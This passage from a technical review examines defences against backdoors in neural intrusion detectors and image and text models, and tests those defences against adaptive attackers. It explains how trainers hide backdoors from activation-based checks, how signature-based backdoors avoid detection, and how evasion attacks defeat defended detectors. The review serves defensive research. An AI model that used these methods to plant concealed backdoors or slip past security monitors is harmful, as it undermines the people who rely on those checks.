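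The score also ignores the direction of the differences. A feature that is harder to exploit in the suspect detector than in the clean copy scores as high as one that is easier to exploit by the same amount, although only the second is a sign of a backdoor.

### Does knowing the trigger make pruning work?

A defender who suspects a particular trigger can remove matching flows from the training data and retrain, if the original data are available. Otherwise the defender can prune the network. Spelter and colleagues compared each neuron's activation on triggered and clean flows, removed the neurons most involved in the backdoor first, and then fine-tuned the network on clean data it had not seen. In the password-guessing tests, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.01 at poisoning rates of 0.002%, 0.01% and 0.05%, although the backdoor had worked every time at 0.01% and 0.05% before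 pruning. At 0.001%, where the backdoor had been weak from the start, its success rate fell to 0.03. At 0.005%, it was still 0.26.

The 0.26 is hard to explain, because the repair worked at both lower and higher rates. Spelter and colleagues point out that 0.005% is the lowest rate at which the backdoor succeeded every time, but they don't say why that would make it more persistent. With only one result per rate, the 0.26 could be chance variation between training runs.

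These results seem to contradict those of Bachl and colleagues, probably because the two studies ranked neurons differently. Suppose one neuron's average activation is 4 on clean flows and 14 on triggered ones, while another's is 0.5 on clean flows and 0.6 on triggered ones. Ranking by low clean activity removes the second neuron first and keeps the one that carries the backdoor, whereas ranking by response to the trigger removes the backdoor neuron first. If most neurons both classify clean traffic and contribute to the backdoor, as the correlations suggest, only ranking by trigger response can find the neurons most important to the backdoor.

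Neither study ran both rankings on the same detector, so other differences could also matter. Spelter and colleagues poisoned timing and packet-rate features, which vary widely in clean traffic. Fine-tuning on clean flows can therefore change the weights for those features, but not the weights for TTL variation.

Knowing the trigger is not always enough to remove a backdoor, either. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) gave the defender the exact trigger and pruned image networks by the difference between average activations on clean and triggered inputs. With an ordinary backdoor, this failed on two of the four combinations of network and dataset, where accuracy dropped below 40% before the backdoor was gone. Response to the trigger is probably the better way to rank units for pruning in flow detectors, but a test on the TTL backdoor would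 be needed to confirm it.

### Cutting the paths that a trigger uses

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* describes a repair that needs no retraining. For any single flow, a ReLU network behaves like a linear formula, because each hidden unit is either inactive or passes on its weighted sum. Høyheim and colleagues use the slope $\beta_j$ of that formula to calculate how much each feature contributes to the logit:

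$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j.$$

In the earlier example, the hidden unit has a weight of $-2$ in the final sum. The unit is inactive for ordinary flows, so the trigger feature contributes nothing through it. When $x_t = 15$, the trigger feature contributes $-30$ in every such flow, while the other features' contributions vary from flow to flow.

The researchers computed these contributions for all flows that the detector called benign and grouped similar flows with a clustering algorithm. They compared each cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster, which they took to represent normal behaviour. An analyst then inspects the features that differ most. To remove the backdoor, the method finds the connections that flows in the suspicious cluster often use between those features and the first hidden layer, and sets their weights to zero.

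The experiments used a public set of about 1.9 million flow records from simulated attacks on a small company. The detector had 121 input features and three hidden layers. The trigger was a highest TTL of 66, while clean flows had values between 62 and 64. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest TTL to 61. The trigger was present in 1% of the data, split equally between malicious and benign flows, and the malicious ones were labelled "benign". The table gives the share of malicious flows that the detector classified correctly.

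| Trigger | No trigger, before repair | No trigger, after repair | With trigger, before repair | With trigger, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34% | 90.91% | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| Two features | 90.91% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |

The repair restored nearly all the lost detection with hardly any damage to the rest. But the sample was probably small, because all these percentages and the overall accuracies match fractions of 231 flows. The change from 91.34% to 90.91% would then be a single flow.

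The method requires data that contain the trigger. A company that trained its detector on a poisoned public dataset has such data, but one that downloaded a finished model may not. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so the analyst has to know which features should matter. Contributions also stood out less with two trigger features than with one. The trigger was also easy to find, because a count of TTL values would have shown thousands of flows at a value that clean traffic never had.

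### Evolutionary trigger search in images

*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also uses an evolutionary algorithm to find triggers, but in images. It checks each image that reaches the network, first using gradients to mark the region that most influenced the network's output, then searching that region for the smallest rectangle that controls the output.

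Each candidate consists of four numbers: the position of the rectangle's top-left corner, its height and its width. A population has 40 candidates. The search uses differential evolution, which mutates a candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two others:

$$v = u + 0.3\,(u_1 - u_2).$$

A child takes each of its four numbers from $u$ or $v$ with equal chance, and replaces its parent if it has a higher fitness. The fitness function is

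$$\text{fitness} = 1000\,a + 1000\,q - \frac{s^2}{S}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if covering the rectangle changes the network's answer and 0 otherwise. The search also pastes the rectangle onto ten clean images, and $q$ is the share that then get the same answer as the suspect image. The last term penalises the rectangle's area $s$ relative to the image's area $S$.

For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a rectangle that exactly covers a 2-by-2 trigger scores almost 2,000, and a 10-by-10 rectangle around the same trigger scores about 1,990. The whole image would also pass both tests, since pasting it replaces the clean images completely, but it would score only 976. The size penalty is small enough that a rectangle's effect counts more than its size, but large enough to rule out selecting the whole image.

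If the winning rectangle changes the network's answer for more than half of a set of clean images, the method treats the input as poisoned and keeps the rectangle as the trigger. To repair the network, the defender pastes the trigger onto two clean images per class, gives them their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network for three epochs. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, training on these images activates the neurons that carry the backdoor and produces a large loss.

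| Defence | Traffic signs | Faces, first network | Faces, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.18% | 100% | 99.39% |
| Random search (NEO) | 12.93% | 13.96% | 7.21% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0% | 7.63% | 6.49% |
| Evolutionary search, filtering only | 0% | 0% | 0.72% |
| Evolutionary search and repair | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives attack success rates. Clean accuracy was at least as high after the repair as before it. Reducing the population from 40 candidates to 10 let between 7% and 15% of the attacks through the filter. NEO comes closest to a random-search control, but it also uses rectangles of fixed size and a different decision rule, so the gap between it and the evolutionary search doesn't measure the benefit of evolution alone.

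Zhou and colleagues also tested lighter repairs that adjust only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. One version needs neither labels nor gradients because it only updates the stored averages and variances. These repairs also worked against triggers that cover the whole image, such as a faint pattern or a slight warp. But for those tests they generated the triggered images themselves, so the rectangle search did not have to find the triggers.

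### From rectangles to sets of flow features

Four numbers can describe a rectangular image patch of any size, because its pixels are next to each other. Flow features have no fixed order, and packet count may be next to duration in one dataset and far from it in another. A trigger can use any combination of features, so with 80 features there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible triples.

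The number of tests grows faster still, because each combination can take many values. Suppose a search tries 20 values per feature and each test takes a millisecond. Testing every single feature takes 1.6 seconds, testing all pairs ($3{,}160 \times 400$ combinations) takes about 21 minutes, and testing all triples takes about seven and a half days. The clean-label trigger of Severi and colleagues used eight features, and there are about 29 billion ways to choose eight features from 80, even before counting their values. A defender could therefore check all pairs, but finding larger triggers requires a search that tests only some of the possibilities.

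This is an inference from the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues tested only images, and Spelter and colleagues searched only one feature at a time. An evolutionary version for flows could encode a candidate as a set of features with a value for each. Its fitness function would need a clean comparison model $g$, because otherwise the search would find ordinary weaknesses of the suspect detector $f$:

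$$F(T) = \text{ASR}_f(T) - \text{ASR}_g(T) - \lambda\,|S|,$$

where $S$ is the set of features in the trigger $T$ and $\lambda$ penalises large sets.

Such a search works best when part of a trigger has some effect. If the backdoor responds only when all eight values are present, a candidate with seven correct values scores no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour it. Somewhat encouragingly, the shortened trigger of Severi and colleagues kept more than half of the full trigger's success rate against their neural network.

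Speed would limit where a defender could use the search. The image version evaluates each candidate on eleven images, so 40 candidates over 11 generations, the length of one published run, take about 5,000 evaluations. Repeating that for every flow on a network with 5,000 flows per second would take about 25 million evaluations per second. Examining a detector once before installing it would be more practical.

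### Combining parts of two suspect networks

A defender with two untrusted networks may be able to remove any backdoors without finding their triggers. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) build a new network by combining some modules (blocks of weights) from one network with the rest from the other. This can break a backdoor because it needs several modules to work together, and two attackers are unlikely to have used the same ones.

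They justify this with a two-layer linear network. Two networks start from the same weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and poisoned training changes them by $\Delta W^i$ in one network and $\Delta W^j$ in the other. For an input $x$, let

$$a = W_2(\Delta W_1^i - \Delta W_1^j)x, \qquad b = (\Delta W_2^i - \Delta W_2^j)W_1x.$$

If we ignore very small terms, when a network uses the average of the two backdoored networks' weights, the distances from its output to those of the two originals add up to $\lVert a+b\rVert$. Switching, which combines the first layer of one with the second layer of the other, gives a total of $\lVert a\rVert + \lVert b\rVert$, which is never smaller. This is only indirect evidence of a repair, since an output can be far from two wrong answers without being right.

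Deep networks have too many possible arrangements to try every one. The text model in the main experiments has 144 modules, so two source networks give $2^{144}$ arrangements. Li and colleagues use an evolutionary search with mutation but no recombination. Its fitness function penalises taking connected modules from the same source or too many modules from one network, and it rewards variety between layers.

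Dong and colleagues describe this fitness as a trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving performance. In the original paper, the score depends only on where each module comes from, and the search never runs the network, so it needs little computation. Two million generations took 2.6 hours on one processor, and the result can be reused for other networks with the same architecture. The defender then uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the few networks that the arrangement can produce.

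The table gives average attack success rates after merging two networks. The backdoored text models had attack success rates of 96% to 100% before merging.

| Networks merged | Averaged weights | Switched modules |
|---|---|---|
| Text: rare-word trigger and inserted-sentence trigger | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Text: rare-word trigger and synonym trigger | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Text: clean network and rare-word trigger | 39.3% | 12.2% |
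| Images: patch trigger and object trigger | 39.6% | 18.5% |
| Images: patch trigger and warping trigger | 12.2% | 11.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Switching beat averaging in every row, but a 40% attack success rate would still be a serious weakness in an intrusion detector. The structural score seems to matter, since an arrangement from a longer search scored higher and reduced the attack success rate by 27.2% compared with one from a search that stopped early.

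The method would be hard to apply to most flow detectors because it assumes that both networks started from the same pretrained weights. If two detectors start from different random weights, the tenth neuron of a layer does something different in each, and a network built from both would probably classify badly. Detectors that companies adapt from one vendor's base model would be better candidates. Even then, a detector with five hidden layers and an output layer has only 64 arrangements if each layer counts as one module, so the defender could test them all on clean traffic without an evolutionary search.

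Two detectors can also contain the same backdoor, for example because their owners trained on the same poisoned download. Li and colleagues report that when both networks had the same trigger, switching still reduced the success rate substantially more than averaging did.

### Attackers who hide the backdoor during training

Most of these methods rely on differences between how a network processes clean and triggered inputs. An attacker who controls the training can reduce those differences. Tan and Shokri added a second network, a discriminator, that tries to tell from the hidden activations whether an input carries the trigger. The backdoored network trains on

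$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) - \lambda\,\ell_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big),$$

where $H(x)$ stands for the hidden activations, $D$ for the discriminator and $\ell_D$ for its loss. $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones. The network lowers its total loss by classifying as the attacker wants and by making the discriminator fail.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are defences that examine hidden activations to find poisoned training samples, remove them and retrain the network. Spectral signatures removes samples whose activations are outliers, while activation clustering divides each class into two groups and removes one. In tests against an ordinary backdoor, spectral signatures reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 1.5%, and activation clustering reduced it to between 0% and 1.9%. When the attacker had hidden the backdoor, the success rate was 89.9%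 to 97.3% after spectral signatures and 74.3% to 96.2% after activation clustering.

A simpler trick defeated pruning that ranks neurons by their response to the trigger. If a backdoor neuron's average activations on clean and triggered inputs are $z_c$ and $z_b$, multiplying both by a tiny $k$ shrinks their difference to $k|z_c - z_b|$, and the neuron drops to the bottom of the ranking. In one test, pruning completely removed the backdoor without rescaling, but lowered accuracy by about eight points. After the rescaling, pruning removed useful neurons instead, and the backdoor's success rate rose as accuracy fell.

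Spelter and colleagues' ranking could have the same weakness if it relies on raw activation differences. Ranking neurons by how much the success rate falls when each is removed would avoid it. The contributions in the active-paths method should also withstand plain rescaling, because $\beta_j$ includes the larger weights that later layers need to compensate. But an attacker could train against that method, for example by penalising large contributions from the trigger features, and Høyheim and colleagues did not test this.

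All of these attacks require control over training, because the attacker has to add a term to the loss. A dishonest vendor or anyone who publishes a ready-made detector has that control, but someone who only uploads a poisoned dataset doesn't.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer if the input contains a valid signature. A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

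The second construction withstands a defender who can read the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, not neural networks in general.

Neither result means that the backdoors in published intrusion detectors are undetectable. Poisoned data alone would not give a network a signature check, and someone who reads the weights might notice one that a trainer had added. The trigger would also have to survive the flow exporter. A signature typically takes hundreds of bits, which the attacker would have to encode in packet counts, sizes and timings precisely enough for the detector to recover them. The proofs do rule out a general test that could certify any detector from an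 untrusted vendor as clean.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove or weaken a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. The defence draws on random self-reducibility, the property that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtracts:

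$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

Each question on its own is completely random, so a trigger in $x$ almost never reaches the model. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, the result is correct at least 98% of the time, whatever $x$ contains. The defender can repeat this with new values of $r$ and take the most common answer. The method needs no access to the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues stress that this depends on the true labels, not the model. An intrusion detector would need a comparable rule that links the correct label of one flow to the labels of random others. Malicious traffic has no obvious rule of this kind, and the sum of two flow records may not even describe a flow that a network could carry.

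## Whether the hardening survives an attacker who adapts to it

Tan and Shokri's attacker hid a backdoor by training the network to evade the defences that would later inspect it. An intruder evading a hardened detector can do something similar by learning how the defence works and designing traffic changes to get past it. Most of the defences described so far have been tested only against fixed attacks, chosen in advance and not adapted to the defence.

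### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

Let $R(d)$ be the accuracy that detector $d$ keeps when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every flow. Exact calculation of $R(d)$ is usually out of reach for a neural network, so experimenters run some attack $a$ and measure the accuracy $R(d,a)$ that remains. No attack can do more damage than the worst permitted changes, so

$$R(d,a) = R(d) + m(d,a), \qquad m(d,a) \ge 0.$$

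The margin $m$ comes from flows that a permitted change would have disguised but that attack $a$ failed to disguise. When an engineer designs a defence by hand, the margin is a measurement error. An evolutionary search ranks its candidates by $R(d,a)$, which includes the margin, so increasing $m$ raises a candidate's rank as much as an equal increase in its true robustness $R$.

The four candidates from the genetic-algorithm example show how much this can matter. Suppose the defender attacks them again with many steps of PGD from several random starts. The accuracies under this stronger attack are invented, like the earlier ones.

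| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Fitness with FGSM | Fitness with the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.475 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.505 |

C falls from first place to last. Even D, which was trained without altered flows, now scores higher than C because its clean accuracy is better. The margin under FGSM was at least 0.70 for C but only about 0.05 for B.

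The error would also have affected later generations. With FGSM in the fitness function, B and C became the parents, and both of their children inherited settings from C. With the stronger attack, the parents are B and A, and the same cut produces (3, 64, 5%) and (4, 64, 20%).

### How a search can select masked gradients

C's result is an example of gradient masking. C's loss might curve so sharply around each flow that an attack taking one large step moves in the wrong direction, while one taking many small steps evades the detector. Other forms of masking can also mislead PGD.

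Multiplying the logistic detector's weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and bias $-0.5$ by 100 multiplies every logit by 100 but keeps its sign, so the detector labels every flow as before. The malicious flow $(0.6, 0.2, 0.4)$ now has a logit of 70, large enough for its score to round to exactly 1, so FGSM leaves the flow unchanged. Yet the altered flow $(0.35, 0.45, 0.15)$ still passes as benign, with a logit of $-17.5$. The rescaled detector would have a higher fitness under FGSM although it is no harder to fool.

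A search that controls the training settings can produce a detector with masked gradients by accident, because longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights both tend to increase the logits. Suppose one setting in 200 masks the gradients. An engineer who tries five settings has about a 2.5% chance of finding one. A search that tries 2,000 independent settings will almost certainly find several, and selection then copies them.

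Adversarial training can have the same problem. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has a coefficient $\beta$ that sets how much weight robustness gets relative to clean accuracy. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review of robustness testing, describes an experiment in which TRADES produced masked gradients at certain values of $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate. A genetic algorithm could easily tune these settings.

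Some searches have used even weaker tests than FGSM. Valentim and colleagues report that two evolutionary methods, R-NAS and RoCo-NAS, score candidates on adversarial images computed in advance on other networks. They consider this an insufficient substitute for attacking each candidate directly. They also noticed that small changes to a design affected accuracy under attack less predictably than clean accuracy, which makes a lucky score more likely.

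Saving computation is only part of the reason to use a weak attack. Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because a strong attack may defeat every candidate, which is a harder problem than the extra computation. In the earlier example, training one detector in batches of 100 flows takes 100,000 gradient computations. Attacking 1,000 validation flows with 100 steps from each of ten starts adds 10,000, only a tenth as many.

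One possible solution is to score each candidate by the average size of the smallest change that fools it. This score can separate two detectors that both fail completely at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ if one first fails at 0.05 and the other at 0.20. For the malicious flow in the logistic example, the smallest change is the logit divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$ before the rescaling and $70/350 = 0.2$ after it, so rescaling would not improve the score. For a network with hidden layers, the defender would have to estimate the smallest change with an attack, and that estimate could again be too large.

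### Defences that later failed

Many defences in image recognition have failed this way. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) summarises three types of misleading gradient and how an attacker can get around each. Shattered gradients come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding, and the attacker substitutes an approximate derivative for those steps. Stochastic gradients come from random operations in the defence, and the attacker averages over many random draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, which the attacker can avoid with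 a change of variables.

In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and got past all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

Automated tests can correct many errors. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, needs no manual settings. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still warns that PGD results depend heavily on the attack's settings and implementation.

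More recent defences have had similar problems. Diffusion purification adds noise to an input and uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. *Auto-ART* cites a re-evaluation which found that flawed gradients and tests with a single random purification had inflated the reported robustness. The defence still failed when it took a majority vote over several purifications.

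Evolved network designs have had much less scrutiny. In *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) evolved an image network using attacks as the fitness function and trained it only on clean images. They reported that it was about as robust as adversarially trained networks. There appears to be no independent test of that network against attacks adapted to it.

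The closest evidence comes from NERO-Net, another evolved network trained only on clean images, which PGD fooled almost every time. This is a good reason to doubt the earlier network's result until someone tests it with stronger attacks, though it doesn't prove that the earlier network would also fail, because the designs and attacks differ.

After adversarial training, gradient masking no longer seems to be NERO-Net's main problem. Valentim and colleagues report that the last two attacks in AutoAttack, one of which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points beyond the first two. If the network's gradients had been badly misleading, the gradient-free attack would probably have lowered accuracy further.

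### An adaptive test, step by step

In an adaptive test of a hardened intrusion detector, the tester first sets the alert threshold $\tau$ on benign flows, for example at a false-positive rate of 1%, then assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defence except its random draws. A malicious flow counts as evaded if any attack in the test gets it past the detector. If three attacks succeed on 30%, 25% and 20% of flows, their combined success rate is at least 30%, and it could be as high as 75% if each attack works on different flows.

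The first attack is PGD on the logit, with many steps and many random starts. The tester increases both numbers until the success rate stops rising. Even without the logit, restarts can overcome some masking. In the rescaled logistic detector, about one random start in 20 lands where the gradient isn't zero, and PGD reaches an evading flow from there, so 50 starts succeed more than 90% of the time. Attacking the logit avoids the zero gradients.

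AutoAttack does much of this automatically by shrinking the step size as the attack progresses. But one of its two loss functions compares the highest logit with lower-ranked ones and needs more than two classes, so it would need replacing for a detector that only separates benign from malicious traffic. AutoAttack also attacks only the model it is given, so it will not work around a separate filter unless the tester includes it in the attack.

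The second step is therefore to attack the whole defended system. If a filter $q$ gives each flow a score for how likely it is that someone altered it, the attacker can include that score in the objective:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),1\big) - \lambda\, q(x+\delta).$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours changes that the filter does not detect. Yuan and colleagues' system sends suspicious flows to a second model, so the attacker has to fool either both the first model and the filter, or the second model.

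APELID+ protects its neural network by rounding each input feature to one of 32 levels, so a test against an adaptive attacker has to cover the whole system, including the rounding. FGSM run on the network alone usually produces changes that the rounding removes, and a gradient attack through the rounding step gets a gradient of zero. But an attacker who knows the 32 levels can look for features whose values are close to rounding up to the next level. For example, 0.300 rounds to 0.290 and 0.307 rounds to 0.323, so a change of 0.007 moves the network's input by 0.032.

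Suppose a detector has 80 features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.003. About 9% of them, or about seven, will be close enough to the next level in the useful direction. Each of these moves by 0.032, for a total of about 0.24. The total without rounding is the same, since $80 \times 0.003 = 0.24$. Rounding would help more with features that are often exactly zero, because zero lies in the middle of a level.

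Attacks on defences that behave randomly need another adjustment. RAILS, which Dong and colleagues include in their survey, evolves a set of examples around every input before classifying it, so a single gradient through it could be very noisy. Averaging 100 independent gradients would make the noise ten times smaller, but the attacker would have to run the defence's evolutionary search 100 times for each step of the attack.

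In the third step, the tester should use attacks that don't need the defended model's gradients, including random changes of the same size, attacks that use only the detector's outputs, and flows altered to fool an undefended copy. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites AutoAttack's gradient-free attack as a reason to think masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results.

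Finally, the tester repeats the attacks with increasing limits on how much they can change the input. The same study tested its image networks at four limits, each twice the last. For a flow detector, the limits should increase until the attack succeeds on every flow, and should cover what a real attacker can change, which may be far more than the limit used in training. Testing at a single limit can miss that a defence works up to that limit but fails just above it.

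### Signs of misleading gradients

Some patterns in published results suggest masking even without an adaptive test. Athalye and colleagues listed several, including a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack within the same limit. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and continue from there, so a well-configured version that keeps its best result should not do worse. The APELID experiments show this pattern, although the unstated attack limits could also explain it.

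A second sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so if the black-box attack does better, the gradient method must have failed. Random changes that succeed where gradient attacks fail suggest the same problem.

The success rate should also reach 100% as the perturbation limit grows, because at a large enough limit the attacker can turn any malicious flow into a copy of a benign one, at least in feature space. A curve that levels off at 60% therefore indicates a failing attack rather than a robust detector. This test would be useful for the ReLU networks that elShehaby and Matrawy found hard to attack, because they suspected gradient masking. A gradient-free attack could help explain why one of AbouKhamis and colleagues' detectors had the same evasion rate under four different attacks.

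None of these signs is necessary for masking. Candidate C would not show the first one, because the many-step attack against it worked much better than FGSM. A defence that passes all the checks may still fail against an attack designed for it.

### Gradient-free attacks on intrusion detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran five gradient-free attacks on three neural detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacker learns only whether a flow passes. The simplest method, the pointwise attack, adds random noise until the detector accepts the flow, then restores the features one at a time, keeping each original value that doesn't bring back the alert. Natural evolution strategies (NES), another of the attacks, estimates a gradient from the detector's decisions on many randomly shifted inputs.

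The attacks could change 22 of the detectors' 65 features, by up to 20% each. When the detectors only separated benign from malicious traffic, the pointwise attack succeeded on 30.9% of 50,000 malicious flows on average and needed about 360 queries per success. NES succeeded on 16.7% and needed about 95,000 queries per success. Hiding the weights and making the gradients useless would therefore not have been enough to protect these detectors from an attacker who could send queries.

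Zhang and colleagues checked that the altered values were consistent, for example that a mean stayed between the corresponding minimum and maximum. But they changed feature values instead of packets, and some of the 22 features describe the target's replies, which an attacker does not control directly. The attacker would also need some feedback on each flow, such as a reply from the target.

The first defence combines the three networks and accepts a flow as benign only if all three agree. All five attacks were run again on the combined system, which is a better test than reusing old flows. Their success rates dropped to between 8.0% and 13.9%.

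They list as an advantage that voting has no derivative, so it should obstruct attacks such as NES that estimate gradients. An obstacle of this kind is gradient masking, and its effect seems small. When the detectors also had to identify the type of attack, NES succeeded on 14.7% of flows against the combined system, compared with an average of 17.2% against the single networks. A white-box attacker could avoid the vote altogether by raising the smallest of the three networks' losses:

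$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{k}\ \ell\big(f_k(x+\delta),1\big).$$

This objective has a usable gradient almost everywhere, but having to fool three networks with one change is still a real obstacle and probably explains most of the improvement.

The remaining 14.7% overstates the attack's effect. About half of it comes from flows labelled "infiltration", and the combined system classified 88% of those as benign even without an attack.

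The second defence is adversarial training on flows altered by FGSM and two multi-step variants. Zhang and colleagues then tested the retrained detectors on the same altered flows that had fooled the originals. Between 38% and 53% of those flows still evaded the single networks, and 81.5% still evaded the combined system that separated only benign from malicious traffic. An adaptive attacker could do at least this well, by reusing the old flows and also computing new ones. The combined system's precision and recall imply that its false-positive rate rose from about 0.7% to 1.1% after retraining.

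The third defence looks for the repeated, similar queries that such attacks send and blocks their source. Zhang and colleagues report that their defences can restore detection to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic. But an attacker who knows about query detection can compute the changes to the traffic on a private model instead of querying the detector. In Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests, between 22% and 70% of the flows that fooled one network also fooled another when the detectors had two classes. With many classes, the share reached 90% for one pair of networks.

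In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) present an attack for an outsider who wants to avoid repeated queries. The attack chooses which features to alter using an analysis of cause and effect and change-point detection, which finds where a series of measurements starts to behave differently. They report that it evades detection with minimal interaction. "Adaptive" here refers to how the attack chooses features. The attacker has no inside knowledge of the detector, so the experiment does not show how a defence would hold up against someone who understands it.

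Their attack does bear on gradient masking, which they list among the existing ways to strengthen a model's architecture. Masking works by making the gradients useless to an attacker, so it would not hinder one who never uses them.

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of probing. It watches for changes in traffic and slightly distorts the features that an attacker seems to be testing, to mislead the attacker. The paper describes the defence as undetectable. An adaptive test would drop that assumption and let the attacker average the results of many probes, or compute the adversarial changes on a substitute model that the distortion does not affect.

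Evolutionary attacks don't need gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) compares a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation and a generative network, with random changes from a Monte Carlo simulation as the baseline. In particle swarm optimisation, candidates move through the feature space towards the best points found so far. The attacks targeted single classifiers and a voting combination of classifiers.

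In Alhajjar and colleagues' experiments, random changes fooled the classifiers nearly as often as the genetic algorithm did, which reflects how fragile the classifiers were. A detector that random changes fool so often has no robustness for an adaptive attacker to overcome, so a hardened detector should at least withstand random changes before it is tested against one. Alhajjar and colleagues did not test detectors hardened against their attacks.

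Some intrusion-detection defences have been tested against adaptive attackers. *AMDS* combines three signals: disagreement between models, uncertainty in their predictions, and unusual feature values. Against white-box attackers who knew its full architecture, its accuracy was 94.4% and the attack success rate was 4.2%. This is better evidence than a test against fixed attacks. However, only two adaptive variants were tested, and the paper states that the result is not a formal guarantee. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

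In their 2024 survey of intrusion-detection research, Ennaji and colleagues found that researchers had only partly addressed adaptive attacks. They judged several defences weak against attackers who change their methods. One defence divides the features into three groups and gives each to a separate network, assuming that attackers are less likely to alter those features. These judgements come from reading the designs, so the weaknesses are plausible but unmeasured.

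### What the evolutionary defences have faced

The table compares the evolutionary defences from the earlier sections. The entries for EMO-GAT and TRG-ASO follow the summaries by Dong and colleagues. A dash means the test did not involve network traffic.

| Defence | Model | Attack used in the search | Attack used in the test | Adaptive test | Realistic traffic | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
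| Alrawashdeh and Goldsmith | Deep-learning intrusion detector | Not public | White-box and backdoor, according to the title | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| GAOR | Random forest and XGBoost intrusion detectors | None, only clean accuracy | ZOO flows made with two other tree models | No | Partly, in the training flows | Not stated |
| EMO-GAT | Neural network | Two attacks | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |
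| TRG-ASO | Neural network | PGD with evolving settings | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |
| MORAS | Image network | One of five attacks, chosen at random | Several standard attacks | Standard attacks only | – | – |
| NERO-Net | Image network | FGSM | FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack | Standard attacks only | – | – |
| Trigger search (Zhou and colleagues) | Image network | Effect of covering and pasting a patch | Several backdoor triggers | Unclear | – | – |
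| Module switching (Li and colleagues) | Text and image networks | None, only the arrangement of modules | Several backdoor triggers | Partly, with the same trigger in both networks | – | – |

Testing only against standard attacks is a less serious limitation for MORAS and NERO-Net than it would be for a system with filters or rounding. Both produce ordinary networks with no extra parts, so a strong white-box attack already targets the whole system.

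GAOR is the only intrusion detector in the table with published results. Its test flows came from attacks on other models, so Thompson and Suomalainen measured resistance to transferred attacks. An attacker who queried the hardened models directly could probably do more damage. GAOR's models are tree-based, so the result is also weak evidence about neural detectors.

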